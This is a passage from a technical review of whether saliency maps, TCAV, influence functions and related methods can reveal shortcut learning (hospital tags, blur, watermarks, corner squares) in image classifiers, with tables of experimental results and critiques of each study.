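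The networks' features changed much less. A simple classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the biased hair-colour network's features and 0.972 from the balanced network's. Finding an attribute in a network's features is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

The follow-up tested whether the patterns help an auditor find mistakes, using five datasets that included hair colour, chest X-rays and Waterbirds. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. The ranking may have worked partly by sorting people by gender or sex, since some patterns were almost entirely male and others entirely female, and the networks made more errors on certain combinations of label and attribute.

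The researchers also changed the marked regions and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a vision transformer, using each pattern's maps.

| Task (attribute) | No change | Shortcut regions masked in the image | Features adjusted once | Features adjusted five times | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
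| Hair colour (gender) | 23.7 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Fluid around the lungs (sex) | 36.9 | 29.6 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 42.5 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tumour tissue (medical centre) | 31.6 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Melanoma (image source) | 38.2 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

The masking tests support the task maps more strongly than the shortcut maps. Masking the regions highlighted in the shortcut maps narrowed the gap for only two of the five tasks, although it should have done so for all five if those regions were responsible for the gap. On Waterbirds, masking the regions highlighted in the task maps lowered the transformer's accuracy by 18.5 points, compared with 2.6 for random regions.

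The feature adjustment weakens features in shortcut regions and, in the first round, also strengthens those in task regions. It narrowed the gap in every task, usually without lowering accuracy. But because the first round makes both changes, the narrower gap doesn't show that the shortcut regions were correctly identified. Only weakening the features in those regions did not reliably help with tumours or melanoma, where the attribute may affect staining, colour or resolution across the whole image.

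In every task, the balanced network had a much smaller gap than the adjusted one. An auditor has to train this network anyway, so a developer could often use it in place of the audited one. The audit is more useful when balancing the data would discard too many images, or when the developer wants to know whether a particular imbalance does any harm.

The method also has several limits:

- It tests one known attribute at a time, so it can't discover a shortcut that nobody suspects.
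- The balanced network may still use the shortcut, and the comparison would then hide some of the audited network's reliance on it.
- A cell's product is positive when both networks rank it higher than expected, but also when both rank it lower. A "shortcut region" may therefore be one that both networks use unusually little.
- Grouping works best when the images line up, as faces and chest X-rays roughly do. Birds appear in different places, and a pattern may mix their positions with the shortcut.
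- Retraining the networks changed which images the audit selected. Two runs agreed on only about 26% to 53% of the riskiest images.

The audit also depends on the quality of the maps it compares. Some saliency methods highlight conspicuous marks regardless of what the network has learned. A mark highlighted equally in all three maps would mostly cancel out, which prevents a false alarm when the mark is harmless but could also hide one that the audited network uses.

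## Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds: whether maps expose a shortcut

An audit like OSCAR starts from a suspected attribute, but many developers don't have one. They look at some saliency maps of a finished classifier and hope that any shortcut will be visible. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works by training some networks to rely on a shortcut and others not to, then comparing their maps.

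The maps showed a hospital tag fairly well when the tag was in the image and the researchers knew where to look. The maps were much worse at showing a blurred background. They also seemed to highlight the tag in networks that did not use it.

### Networks with a known shortcut

The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class. The other cues were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The blur is a shortcut here, unlike in Debiased-CAM.

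A network trained on such images may still ignore the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a "spurious score":

$$SC = P\big(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the class the network predicts for *x*, an image without the cue, *x + c* is the same image with the cue added, and *j* is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose a network assigns 800 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. The score is 0.9 if adding the tag changes 720 of these predictions to pre-puberty, and 0.05 if it changes 40.

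The researchers counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a normal network could still rely on a shortcut in the data other than these three cues.

The two thresholds exclude networks that rely moderately on a cue, as Nauta and colleagues' skin cancer classifier did after debiasing. Such networks are probably harder to distinguish from normal ones using maps than the extreme cases in this study were.

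### Three tests of a map

Adebayo and colleagues used the networks to test three things:

- **Known shortcut:** When the image contains the cue, does the shortcut network's map match a target that highlights only the cue?
- **Unknown shortcut:** When the image does not contain the cue, does the shortcut network's map look different from a normal network's? If the two look alike, the map gives a developer no reason for concern.
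- **False alarm:** When the image contains the cue but the network ignores it, does the map still look like a shortcut network's map, or like the target?

They compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Pairs of unrelated natural images scored below 0.005.

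The study covered four saliency methods: input gradients and integrated gradients, which appeared earlier, plus SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and the study used 50. Guided backpropagation lets only positive signals through during the backward pass.

### Results for the hospital tag

The table gives the average SSIM for the hand X-rays.

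| Comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tag network's map and the tag region | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown: tag network's and normal network's maps, no tag in image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal network's and tag network's maps, tag in image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal network's map and the tag region | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

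The last row shows that the maps matched the tag region moderately well even when the network ignored the tag. This weakens the encouraging results in the first row, where guided backpropagation did best. The two kinds of network differed by only 0.09 to 0.21. For dog breeds, the difference nearly vanished. With input gradients, the normal networks' maps matched the tag region slightly better than the tag networks' maps (0.76 against 0.71).

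One possible reason is that saliency methods favour conspicuous marks, as the title of *Feature salience* (2026), a later study with watermarks, suggests. Another is the similarity index, SSIM, which is usually calculated in small windows and averaged. Two empty windows match perfectly, so a blank map would score above 0.9 against a tag that covers a few per cent of the image. A score of 0.56 therefore does not mean that 56% of the saliency was on the tag, and some of the apparent false alarms may reflect areas that were dark in both maps.

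Guided backpropagation had the highest score for known tags but was also the most prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps from methods of this type hardly depend on the network's later layers. This would explain why guided backpropagation's maps for tag networks and normal networks were so similar on untagged images (SSIM of 0.75).

The other three methods are harder to judge on untagged images. Their scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two kinds of network did produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps did not reveal the tag, which is possible because two networks' maps can differ for many reasons, including their random starting weights. Comparing pairs of normal networks would show how much difference to expect without a shortcut, but the paper doesn't report this. A developer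 would also usually have no normal network to compare with.

### Why a blurred background is harder to see

The next table compares tags and blur. Each range covers the four saliency methods.

| Task | Tag network's map and the tag region | Blur network's map and the blurred region | Blur network's and normal network's maps, blur in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.47–0.51 |
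| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.47–0.73 |

For every task and method, the blur network's map looked more like a normal network's map than like the blurred region. A developer could examine an image that contained the shortcut and still see an ordinary-looking map.

A separate appendix table gives much higher blur scores on the hand X-rays, between 0.49 and 0.92, for what may be the same comparison. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the gap between tags and blur is uncertain. Its conclusions match the lower figures.

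Blur, unlike a tag, covers most of the picture. A network could detect it from any patch of background, or from the contrast between a sharp hand and its blurred surroundings. In the second case, a faithful map might highlight the outline of the hand, and a doctor could easily mistake this for attention to the bones.

The target may also be unfair because it treats the whole background as equally important. If a network detected blur in one corner, a map that correctly highlighted only that corner would get a low score.

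Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They gave photographs of two bird species random labels, then altered a region of every positively labelled image by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Since nothing else predicted the label, a network with high accuracy had to rely on the altered region, and nearly all the heat in its saliency map should have been there. In Adebayo and colleagues' images, by contrast, the bones still predicted the label, so a shortcut network could have used both the bones and the cue.

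None of the five saliency methods that Zhou and colleagues tested consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which estimates each part's contribution by hiding different combinations of parts. On average, it put 69% of the heat in regions that covered 40% of the image. Its success depended strongly on the type of cue, and no method reliably found the less visible cues.

The methods also often showed a watermark's influence better when it was present than when it was absent. A network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class, but the map then has no object to highlight. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP maps on chest X-rays and found that the network treated a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart. They warn, however, that such maps may miss image-wide cues, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

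### Explanations based on concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to saliency maps. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When they tested the shortcuts directly as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between shortcut networks and normal ones.

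Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user would not have to guess. In the researchers' test, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The second alternative, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the network's loss on a test image. When the network relied on a shortcut and the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue. Again, the developer has to choose the right test image. A standard check on such rankings, the share of top images that belong to the test image's class, can be misleading, because it improved when the network relied on a shortcut.

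### What 200 participants recommended

To find out whether explanations help people, the researchers asked 200 participants to rate dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend them for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups had been told about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

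| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut network, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told about possible shortcuts.

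That conclusion depends on requiring a clear rejection. Among participants who had not been told, all three explanations lowered the median for the shortcut network from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these drops as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad, the shortcut network also got a lower median than the normal one in both groups, so the maps may have made people slightly more cautious. With influential training images, both networks got a median of 3, so that explanation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

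These one-point differences are weak evidence. Participants who had been told about shortcuts but saw only predictions gave the shortcut network a higher median rating than the normal one. Fifty-one participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field, but the medians don't show whether the experts did better.

Saliency maps may even make it harder for people to spot a shortcut. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the maps can lead people to overlook important attributes that aren't highlighted, and blur could be one of these.

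### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task, they compared ideal maps, which highlighted exactly what each network used, with maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1 on the three SSIM measures, but the noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise score almost zero, so SSIM presumably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled.

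Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity index with a classifier, called the judge here, that looks at one explanation and predicts whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each cue, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Train the judge on explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
3. Test the judge on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

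The Explainer Divergence Score is the judge's accuracy, so a score of 50% means the judge found no useful information. The cues were a small square, a vertical stripe, and noise added to every pixel. The networks classified shapes in two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The table gives the results for integrated gradients. The "shortcut class" is the class that had the cue in training.

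| Cue | dSprites: all images | dSprites: shortcut class, cue absent | dSprites: other classes, cue absent | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut even when the cue was missing from the image. Images from the shortcut class may be especially revealing because the network's output still depends on the area where the cue would be. The results for other classes in 3dshapes are more surprising, since Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those maps.

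This doesn't contradict the user study, because the judge, unlike people, was trained on maps from 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was known. That information wasn't available to the saliency method. A developer who could build such a training set would already know which cue to test, and could test it directly by adding it to images.

A more useful test would be whether a judge trained on networks that use a stripe can recognise one that uses a square. Success would suggest that shortcuts leave a general trace in the maps. The judge may also have detected a side effect of the altered training images. For instance, a network that can rely on a stripe might learn the shapes less well, which might make its maps more diffuse.

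### Looking for the shortcut in the training images

When the cue is absent from the test image, another option is to look for it in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, proposed a saliency map of a training image that shows which of its pixels affected the prediction for a particular test image. The method first measures how strongly the two images are related in the network:

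$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{train}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{test})\big)$$

Here *z* is an image with its label, 𝓛 is the loss, and the gradient ∇_θ is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the loss fastest. *S* is close to 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so that a training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image, and close to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so that the step raises the test image's loss. The map is the gradient of *S* with respect to the training image's pixels, averaged over noisy copies of that image as in SmoothGrad.

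To try it on a shortcut, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the corner. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such error, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. The map for the most influential training image highlighted the red square.

The network had learned to treat a square as a feature of every sheep. The test image had no square for the Grad-CAM map to highlight, so the map would have misled a developer, who might have concluded that the network focused on the right animal but had trouble recognising it.

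This is only one example, and the larger test covers an easier case. Bacha and George put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network labelled more of the patched ships as dogs, and more of the strongest heat in the training images fell on the patch. Because the ships also had the patch, an ordinary saliency map of the ship might have revealed it too, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

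They also checked whether the maps mark pixels that matter for training. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training image, trained the network for one more step on the masked image, and measured the loss on the related test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of pixels raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%. So the maps contain information about training, at least for small images and a single step.

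The method still relies on a person to recognise the shortcut. A red square is easy to notice, but Bacha and George did not test blur, and with a blurred background the training map might highlight scattered parts of the scenery, much as an ordinary map does.

### Checking a debiased classifier

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier to ignore hospital tags and then shows that its saliency map for an untagged X-ray highlights the bones. The map may have highlighted the bones before retraining too, because that X-ray had no tag to highlight. It is therefore weak evidence that retraining worked.

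In the Explainer Divergence Scores tests, the judge was right 59% of the time for dSprites images from other classes without the square. As a rough estimate, if half of all networks rely on the square and the judge's two kinds of error are equally common, a verdict of "no shortcut" lowers the probability of reliance only from 50% to 41%. A person without the judge's training would probably learn even less.

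Maps of images that contain the cue are more informative. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to use such images and to compute the map for the class that had the cue in training. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tested a visible watermark, pooling the maps of many images to rank 12 image segments by importance. With 25% watermarking in training, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average, although its effect on accuracy was only 3.6%. However, every image in that test had the watermark.

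Even on images with the cue, changes in the map may not match changes in the network's reliance on that cue. Zhou and colleagues followed their networks during training, when rising accuracy meant that the networks must have been relying more on the altered region. The share of heat in that region rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations of saliency method and alteration, the trend was slight or erratic, so a developer comparing maps from before and after debiasing could also miss a real drop in reliance.

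Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a network that has to use a known cue and check that their saliency method highlights it. If the method fails to highlight blur in this test, a map of the real classifier that doesn't highlight blur is no evidence against a blur shortcut.

The spurious score is a more direct check for a suspected cue. It works as well for blur as for a tag because the cue doesn't need to have a location. If no one suspects a particular cue, testing on images from a different source, as Viviano and colleagues recommend for X-rays, can at least reveal that something the classifier relies on has stopped working.

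## Watermarks: whether maps reflect what the model learned

In the hospital-tag experiments, networks that ignored the tag still had maps that seemed to highlight it. A map may therefore depend less on what the network learned than on what stands out in the picture. *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, separated these two influences by training cat-or-dog classifiers on pictures that differed only in where a watermark appeared. The watermark's presence in a test picture had a large effect on the maps, while its link to the class in training had a small effect.

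### Three ways to train on a watermark

The researchers made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with text near the top of the picture.

- The linked version had the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- The balanced version had it on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- The clean version had no watermarks.

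They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts, and tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The table gives the average AUC.

| Training pictures | Linked test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

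The linked networks did best only when the watermark went with dogs. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it did not, whereas the balanced networks scored 0.89 in both cases. Only the linked networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. They also used the animal, since a classifier that detected only the watermark would have an AUC of only 0.80 on linked pictures and 0.50 on balanced ones.

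The watermark affected even the clean networks, which had never trained on it. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on linked ones. Most of the marked pictures in the linked set were dogs, so the extra fall suggests that the watermark pushed these networks slightly towards "cat". AUC was still highest on clean pictures and lowest on linked ones when the researchers moved the watermark to a random place in each picture.

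### Four reasons to highlight a watermark

The researchers considered four reasons why a map might highlight the watermark, and worked out what pattern each would produce.

| Reason | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the watermark helped to predict the class in training | Much more importance in the linked networks' maps than in the others, with or without the watermark in the picture |
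| Suppression: the network uses the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the animal | Much more importance in the balanced networks' maps than in the clean networks' maps |
| Novelty: the watermark did not appear in training | High importance only in the clean networks' maps of marked pictures |
| Visual salience: the watermark stands out | High importance in all the networks' maps of marked pictures |

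Informativeness should affect unmarked pictures too, because an empty spot where the watermark usually sits is evidence for "cat".

To see how suppression works, suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats using two pixels. A dog adds 1 to the first pixel and a cat adds nothing, while the lighting adds the same unknown amount to both pixels. If the first pixel is 3, the picture could show a dog with lighting of 2 or a cat with lighting of 3. The second pixel measures only the lighting, so on its own it can't distinguish the animals. But subtracting it from the first pixel leaves 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The best classifier therefore gives the two pixels weights of equal size and opposite sign, and a faithful map has to highlight both.

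A translucent watermark can create the same situation. If it covers a dog's ear, it brightens the ear. A network can estimate this brightening from the part of the watermark over plain background and subtract it. Such a network depends on the watermark's pixels without treating the watermark as a sign of either animal.

### What the maps highlighted

The researchers prepared every test picture both with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods. These were integrated gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and deconvolution, which lets only positive signals through on the way back from the output to the pixels. They then compared the watermark's pixels with the whole picture:

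$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i}|a_i|}$$

Here *a_i* is the importance of pixel *i*, *W* is the set of watermark pixels, and *D* is the number of pixels in the picture. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel has twice the average importance. The table gives the average ratios for marked pictures.

| Method | Linked networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
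|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, all the ratios were between about 1.0 and 1.2.

Visual salience fits these results best. Informativeness cannot explain why the clean networks had the highest ratios, and novelty cannot explain why the linked and balanced networks also had high ones. If suppression were the explanation, the balanced networks' maps would show more importance than the clean networks' maps, but they showed less.

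The researchers measured the size of each effect with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. Whether the test picture contained the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while linked versus balanced training accounted for only 2% or 3%.

That second figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because it includes unmarked pictures, whose maps hardly differed between networks. For marked pictures alone, the share is about 10% to 20%, based on a rough calculation from the study's means and standard errors. This is still too little to identify a shortcut from one network's maps, because the ratios of linked and balanced networks overlap heavily.

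The maps did depend on the network in another way. In the comparison of balanced and clean training, the training data accounted for 10% to 33% of the variation. This difference would mislead a developer looking for shortcuts, because the highest ratios came from networks trained on images without watermarks.

### An edge filter and reversed colours

For comparison, the researchers applied a Laplace filter, which uses no network and marks edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours. Its output had average ratios of 1.7 on marked pictures and 1.1 on unmarked ones, almost the same as those of the balanced networks' integrated gradients maps.

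A further test showed that some of the saliency methods do not work like edge filters, despite the similar ratios. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, the edges were just as strong, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the linked and balanced networks. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

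Much of the reversal occurs because integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from the baseline. The baseline was zero, which means black in the usual coding and white in the reversed one. A pale watermark is far from black and close to white, so reversing the coding lowers its score even if the network responds to it just as strongly. The apparent bias toward conspicuous marks is therefore partly an effect of their distance from the baseline. A developer could check for this by computing the map with both a black and a white baseline.

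### Lightness as a shortcut

The second experiment used a cue with no location. The researchers stored 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles as separate hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the linked version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

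Networks trained on the linked version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC fell from 0.97 on linked pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones, a much larger drop than with the watermark.

An ordinary heat map could not show such a cue, so the researchers measured the lightness channel's importance relative to the average of all three channels. For four of the five methods, lightness had more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever version the network had trained on. This pattern is wrong for the linked networks, because a dark picture was as good a sign of an animal as a bright one was of a vehicle. A faithful map should therefore give lightness extra importance in both.

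Deconvolution came closest to the right pattern. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures for the linked networks, and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks. But it also highlighted watermarks in networks that had not learned to use them, so this result doesn't make it a reliable way to detect shortcuts.

### False alarms and faithfulness

A network trained on balanced data can therefore have a map that looks like evidence of a shortcut. With four of the five methods, a watermark pixel had about 1.7 times the average importance in the balanced networks' maps. A developer might then retrain a network to remove a shortcut it doesn't use. The researchers warn that retraining could even reduce accuracy if the network was using the watermark's pixels for suppression.

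The result also weakens a famous example of saliency maps working, in which the maps for a horse classifier highlighted a copyright tag. The tag was correlated with horses in that dataset, but the maps might have highlighted such a conspicuous mark even if the classifier didn't rely on it, so the highlighting alone was weak evidence that it did.

A map that falsely signals a shortcut can still be faithful. The researchers judged the maps by whether the watermark was informative about the class in the training data, but faithfulness concerns what the model's output depends on. The clean networks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so their output depended on the watermark, and a map that highlights it is right to that extent. The balanced networks' AUC hardly changed, but their output may still have depended on the watermark, which could have raised the "dog" score in some pictures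 and lowered it in others. Comparing each network's scores for marked and unmarked copies of the same picture would show how much it depended on the watermark, but the researchers report only AUC.

Other choices limit how far the result generalizes. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each pixel's effect. The watermark should count towards "dog" in a linked network but might count towards either class in a balanced one, so signed maps could separate the two better. The link was also moderate, at 80% against 20%, and a network that relied almost entirely on the watermark might have a more distinctive map. The watermark experiment used one small network design, with every saliency method at its default settings.

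### Why the necktie maps changed

Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that debiasing could move relevance away from neckties, which seems to conflict with the finding that maps barely change when training does. The teams compared different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

The necktie study compared maps of the same photographs before and after debiasing, so any change in the maps had to come from the network, not from how conspicuous the tie was. But even a tiny average drop could pass the study's significance test. By that standard, the watermark maps also respond to training, since the linked networks had higher ratios than the balanced networks for every method, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. For integrated gradients, going from linked to balanced training would lower the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.7. A test for any reliable drop would detect this, even though the watermark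 would still be one of the most prominent things in the map.

The necktie maps also kept their signs, and the methods that changed the maps most acted directly on the network's response to ties. Balanced training is a weaker intervention because it only makes the watermark useless as a clue to the class, and the network can still use the watermark's pixels for suppression.

So a drop in heat on the same pictures is some evidence that the network has changed, but the amount of heat in a single map is poor evidence of a shortcut.

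### Grad-CAM behind a wall

The watermark study tested five methods but not Grad-CAM, which most of the debiasing experiments use. Grad-CAM combines late feature maps and does not multiply by pixel values, so it may not share the other methods' bias toward bright pixels, though it has a different weakness.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) tested CAM-based saliency maps on a network that could not use the bottom of the picture. The researchers started from the VGG-16 design, whose last feature grid has 14 rows of cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the later layers. The remaining cells still draw on some pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows cannot affect the output. The network was still a realistic classifier, since its five best guesses on ImageNet included the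 right label 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design with those connections intact.

The researchers then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the hidden strip. They scored each map by dividing its norm within the strip by its norm over the whole map, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful map would score 0, and a uniform map would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on one set of pictures and 0.22 on the other. Of the eight related methods in the comparison, only HiResCAM scored 0.

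This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map on a 2×2 grid has the value 4 in one top cell and one bottom cell and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer adds up the top cells and ignores the bottom ones. The gradient is 1 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.5 and applies that weight everywhere, which gives a heat of 2 in each of the two active cells. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 4 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which matches what the network uses.

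This failure can't occur in the last feature layer of networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which average each feature map before classifying. The average weights every cell equally, so the gradient is the same across the grid and Grad-CAM produces the same map as HiResCAM. Many of the debiasing experiments used such networks. The failure can occur in VGG-16 because its next layer has separate weights for each cell.

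Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied a simple masked network with random weights, a single-layer classifier and more than 20 filters. They proved that, on average, Grad-CAM gives positive heat to any patch that isn't completely black, even in the half of the image that the network ignores. The guaranteed minimum heat rises with the patch's pixel values. This resembles the bias toward bright areas in the watermark study, but the proof covers only untrained networks.

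Grad-CAM passes the 2018 sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when the network's weights change. The leaf-disease maps in *AgroVisNet* passed a similar test. These tests rule out the possibility that a map is only an edge filter, but they don't show that the network's output depends on every area Grad-CAM highlights.

### Shapes with a known answer

Another way to check a map is to build pictures in which only the object indicates the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed filled and outlined circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied each shape's colour, size, angle and position, and drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same source. Networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes, and the correct map highlights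 the shape. The colours and clutter also make the shape less conspicuous than a pale logo, so it is harder for a method to succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

The researchers mainly used these pictures to test which measures of map quality can be trusted. They scored ten saliency methods by how closely their maps matched the shapes, then checked which of the usual measures agreed with those scores. Average drop, which is how far the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of a picture are kept, agreed least. A map that highlights too much therefore does well on this measure. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels had an average drop comparable to those of real methods.

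A measure called ROAD did better. It removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and compares the loss of confidence. Domeniconi and colleagues improved on it slightly for the shapes by combining it with two other measures. Their finding weakens the evidence for Grad-CAM in studies that rely on average drop, including part of that in *AgroVisNet*.

The experiment provides little evidence about Grad-CAM itself, because the ten methods included Grad-CAM++ and other variants but not the original. It also didn't include a shortcut, so a method could score well by finding the shape and still fail to distinguish a network that uses a watermark from one that doesn't.

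### A white square in the corner

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, September 2026) includes a small experiment that tests Grad-CAM on a known shortcut. It uses tiny photographs of cats and cars, with 300 training pictures per class. One network trained on the original pictures, and another trained on pictures with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car picture and no cat picture. The last two columns show how often the hottest point of the map lay on the square or where it would have been.

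| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Input-gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The ordinary network was 86.5% accurate without the square, so the square made little difference to it. Here the maps separated the two networks almost perfectly, which seems to contradict the watermark study.

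However, the hottest point is a stricter test than average importance. In the ordinary network's maps, the square could have had twice the average heat and still never have contained the hottest point. The shortcut was also much stronger, with the square on every car and no cat, and the network became much less accurate without it. Perhaps maps can identify a network that depends almost entirely on one small mark, but not one that uses both a mark and the animal.

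The comparison also lacks the most useful control from the watermark study, a network trained with the mark equally common in both classes. Without that control, the experiment can't show whether Grad-CAM would wrongly highlight a square that appeared in the training images but didn't predict the class.

The 92% for pictures without the square is surprising, because the map highlights a corner with nothing unusual in it. If this result held more widely, Grad-CAM could reveal a shortcut in pictures that don't contain it, which the methods tested on hospital tags did not clearly do. Birchfield suggests that the network's internal processing stays tied to that corner. But a convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere, so something in the corner must still activate them, possibly the border of the picture. A shortcut away from the border might not show up in pictures that lack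 it. This is one demonstration on a very small network, and it needs repeating on larger networks before anyone relies on it. It also comes from a book that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction.

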